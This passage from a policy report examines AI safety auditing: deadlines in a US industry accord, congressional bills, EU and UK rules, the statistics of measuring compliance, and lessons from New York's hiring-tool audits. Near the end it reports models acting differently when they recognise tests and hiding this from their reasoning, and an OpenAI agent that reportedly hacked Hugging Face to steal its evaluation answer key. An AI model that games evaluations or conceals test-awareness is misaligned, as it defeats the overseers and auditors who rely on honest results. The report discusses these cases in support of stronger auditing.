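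The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each has to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

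Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors have to finish. Besides the gaps that Desai criticised, over who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, the published commitments leave undefined:

- whether the audit covers models, products or the whole company
- what the auditor can see
- who reads the report
- what happens if the company fails

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a consulting firm. It is also unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI could count the assessors they already have.

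The deadlines are also a problem because the auditors arrive a month before the internal standards are due, so they may at first have no standards to audit against. They could help the companies write the standards, but they would then be auditing against their own advice.

The accord is still worth having if it gets outside auditors into companies that have never let them in. It could also provide practical experience before the Illinois audits begin. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if the federal text has substantially equivalent requirements for independent audits. The accord is very unlikely to qualify in its present form.

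### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed an audit requirement for leading AI developers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called one proposal, the FRONTIER Act, "a meaningful step forward" but objected that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. This objection is serious because an auditor who arrives after an incident can't reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down. A separate proposal, a June discussion draft, would shield licensed AI verifiers from most lawsuits.

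Anthropic has called for binding rules, but the administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

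### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act does not say who has to do the testing. The voluntary code of practice gives more detail for companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the Act.

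Signatories must run their own tests and also use independent evaluators. They are exempt from using independent evaluators if they can't find a qualified one, or if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model they have already assessed. A company that can't find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Exempting such companies was understandable in 2025, but it will become harder to justify as the number of evaluators grows.

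The code also covers testing after release. Signatories have to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These are some of the protections researchers asked for in their 2024 safe-harbour proposal. The time limit is an improvement on OpenAI's arrangement with its embedded assessors, which has no announced maximum delay.

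Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so if a company's documents are not enough to establish whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a company that refuses access or breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

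Among these instruments, only the Commission's evaluation power lets a public authority choose the assessor against the company's wishes, so the assessor does not depend on the company for future access. But these evaluations are optional and have no regular schedule, so they will be useful only if the Commission has enough staff to recognise when one is needed.

### The United Kingdom

The British government has treated auditing mainly as an industry to develop. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted over 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and valued it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. That valuation overstates the supply of outside auditors, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap forecast that the market would grow to more than £18.8 billion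 by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI.

The roadmap promised an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts who would develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. It did not require any AI company to be audited, and no law requiring audits seems to have followed. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and it is unclear how much of the plan its successor will keep.

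## Measuring whether a company complies

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to state whether an AI developer has "substantially complied" with the state's new law. To judge this, an auditor must interpret what the law requires, choose what to count, set a threshold, draw a sample and decide what the result means, and honest auditors could disagree at any of these steps.

### From a written duty to a verdict

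Suppose a chatbot has a duty not to encourage self-harm. The word "encourage" clearly covers a reply that urges a user to self-harm, but it may or may not cover one that agrees with a user who calls self-harm a sensible way to cope. The wording would allow one auditor to count only replies that urge or praise self-harm, and another to also count replies that make it seem reasonable.

The dispute over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that, in that dispute, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law.

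The auditor then needs an indicator, which is the thing to count. Suppose 1,000 test conversations contain 20 replies each, and ten of the conversations include one bad reply. The chatbot has failed in 1% of conversations but 0.05% of replies. Counting conversations seems better for this duty, because a single bad reply can cause the harm.

A poor indicator can make a duty almost meaningless. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on promises they made in 2023, including one to protect children. The indicator for that promise was whether a company takes steps to protect children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

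The third step is to set a limit on failures. An auditor who reads "must not" literally would treat one confirmed failure as a breach. Another might allow five failures in 10,000 conversations, because no current chatbot is perfect. If users have a million such conversations a month, that limit allows 500 failures a month. A regulator, rather than an auditor, should set the limit, because doing so means deciding how much harm to accept.

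Auditors can also disagree about which conversations to test. One might imitate what users typically write, while another might use the cases clinicians consider most dangerous and would probably find a higher failure rate in the same chatbot. Both samples are defensible, but a failure limit set for ordinary conversations makes little sense for the most dangerous ones.

Finally, the auditor has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is five failures in 10,000 conversations, and the auditor finds two in a test of 10,000 independent conversations. The best estimate is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 6.3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. An auditor who requires proof of a breach would pass the chatbot, while one who requires proof of compliance would fail it. For a duty that protects people from serious harm, requiring proof of compliance seems right, because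 otherwise a company could improve its chances of passing by paying for fewer tests.

Two auditors who disagree only about what "encourage" means can reach opposite verdicts from the same transcripts. Suppose that, out of 10,000 conversations, one contains a reply that urges self-harm and eight others contain a reply that only makes it seem reasonable. An auditor who reads the word narrowly counts one failure and can say that the rate is below five in 10,000. An auditor who reads it broadly counts nine and can't pass the chatbot. Both should publish the count under each reading, so that a regulator who prefers the other reading can see what difference it makes.

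### How many conversations it takes

If an auditor runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises by more than half.

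| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A test of this size can also fail good products. A chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations fails half as often as a limit of one in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 285,000. An auditor can be fairer by running more trials and allowing a few failures, but that takes more work. If a person needs five minutes to read a conversation, reading 30,000 takes 2,500 hours.

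These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. An auditor is unlikely to invent 30,000 unrelated situations, and might instead write 300 and have a language model reword each one 100 times. As with repeated runs of one question, the results would be correlated. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

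Here *m* is the number of versions of each situation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials provide as much information as about 2,750 independent ones. The auditor could then rule out only failure rates above about 1.1 in 1,000, which is 11 times the intended limit. If all versions of a situation gave the same result, the trials would provide only as much information as 300 independent ones.

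The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Suppose 1% of real conversations are very long, and the chatbot fails in 2% of those and never in the rest. Its overall failure rate is two in 10,000, but an auditor who tested only short conversations would never see a failure.

An auditor who knew about the long conversations could learn more from far fewer tests. This chatbot would fail about six times in 300 independent long conversations. If a better chatbot had no failures in 300, its failure rate in long conversations would be below about 1%, so those conversations could add no more than about one in 10,000 to its overall failure rate. The auditor needs the company's usage records to find out how common long conversations are and whether failures are concentrated in them.

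### New York's law on hiring tools

Some of the best evidence on measuring compliance comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit on their websites and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits and notices a few months after the law took effect, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

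These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or outweighs every other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and only one be covered. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and 23 of the 26 who answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

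The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a missing audit from an exemption. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate could therefore have been anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. The sample was drawn largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs.

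A law can avoid much of this problem by making every employer state whether it uses a covered tool and, if not, why it is exempt. The Illinois law on AI developers defines more clearly which companies it covers, using revenue and computing power, but outsiders may struggle to check how much computing power a company used to train a model.

The published audits were also hard to interpret. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them. The audits' main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

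By this definition, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, so they could reach different conclusions from the same selection rates. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and the first is very small. An auditor who includes the first group gives the third a ratio of 0.67, but one who excludes it gives the third a ratio of 0.8.

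The ratios are also uncertain because some applicants do not state their race or sex. Such data were missing in 83% of the audits. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio for women would fall to 0.67 if the tool had rejected them all and rise to 1 if it had selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, an assumption they consider unrealistic. When they assumed that these applicants were distributed like the others, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

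### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether 16 AI companies keep their voluntary commitments to the White House. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each had answered "yes" at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the scores, so they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance before the team discussed the disagreements. Wang and colleagues identify the vague wording of the commitments as a core cause of these disagreements.

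The scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it got no credit. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that did not make audio or image models automatically received full marks. An auditor with access to company records could correct the first problem, and a "not applicable" category would solve the second.

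*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks, rather than compliance with them, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make much stronger promises without devising new ones.

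This study did not test whether companies kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of the model and its tests) despite having committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI, where the study was done, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The paper discloses this, but a reader might still want someone else to score G42.

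Scorecards rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Google DeepMind came third and Meta fourth. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scope, because they read only the frameworks, while the other scorecards also covered areas such as safety research. They also gave Google DeepMind less credit for discretionary wording such as "may be updated".

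None of these scorecards is a compliance audit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the institute's grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

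### Why a pass can mislead

A company may change its product after the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For the self-harm duty, the assumptions might be that the company has not changed the model, its standing instructions or its filters. This is more informative than a fixed expiry date. But if an audit takes three weeks and the company updates the chatbot every two weeks, the findings will expire before the auditor can publish them. The auditor would have to decide which changes are too minor to matter, and auditors could differ on that too.

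Companies can also change their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of each revision would learn what had changed. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

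An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it. Other model runs checked the results, but no second person did the coding independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Whatever the exact figures, an auditor should name the version of the policy used and keep a copy, because some companies replaced the text without changing the version label. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several revisions. In the one that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes.

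A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models respond differently depending on who they think is asking (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people they took to be employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder for auditors to notice.

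More trials can't correct for a chatbot that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a chatbot fails in one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, but recognises 90% of test conversations and never fails in those. Its failure rate in the test will be one in 10,000. A larger test would measure that rate more precisely, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in ordinary conversations.

Companies can also tune a product to do well on the test. If a company knows that the auditor counts helpline numbers, it can make the chatbot add one to every sad conversation without improving the rest of the reply. An auditor can detect some of this by writing new situations and having clinicians read whole replies. AI agents may also look for the test answers on their own. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), state officials wrote that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face to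 steal the answer key to its own safety evaluation.

Companies can turn even a sound audit into misleading publicity, a practice known as audit-washing. Gerchick and colleagues found that a hiring software vendor claimed its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor "passed" tools when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Some audits used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, so they could not show how a tool treats real people.

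Companies can also choose which audits to publish. In the audits that the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because it could be used against them in a discrimination case. A law could prevent this by requiring auditors to register each audit before starting it and to send the result directly to the regulator.

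### Monitoring, real conversations and incident reports

Brundage and colleagues propose different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters in depth, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tests would continuously check how the product behaves.

Automated monitoring can catch a filter that stopped working overnight, but it produces false alarms. An auditor who ran one test a day and investigated every result with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance would get about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but take longer to detect a small deterioration. The company might also learn to recognise the monitoring account, so the auditor should change the accounts and the questions.

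Reviews triggered by updates work only if the auditor hears about the updates. A company could also make twenty changes that are each too small to trigger a review but together make the chatbot much less careful. A sensible rule would require a review after any major change and after a fixed period, and would require the company to log every change between reviews.

Sampling real conversations avoids unrealistic tests and the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because real conversations are the best evidence of how often a known failure occurs,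 while invented ones are better for finding out what a new model might do.

A random sample may also contain very little relevant material. If one conversation in 200 mentions self-harm, a sample of 30,000 will include about 150 that do. If the auditor found no failures in the whole sample, it could say that the chatbot fails in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations overall, but it could not rule out a failure rate of 2% when users mention self-harm. A parent would care much more about the second figure. The auditor could search the logs for relevant conversations, but would miss those in which users only hint at what they mean. These conversations are also some of the most private people have, so the company would have to remove identifying details and let the auditor read them only in a secure setting. And because the company holds the logs, the auditor would need a way to check that they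 are complete.

Incident reports can reveal harm that tests and samples missed, but they are hard to turn into a failure rate because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. A company that looks harder for problems will report more of them and may appear less safe than a careless competitor. Reporting rules also have gaps. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An auditor should therefore investigate serious incidents but not treat a year without reports as evidence of compliance.
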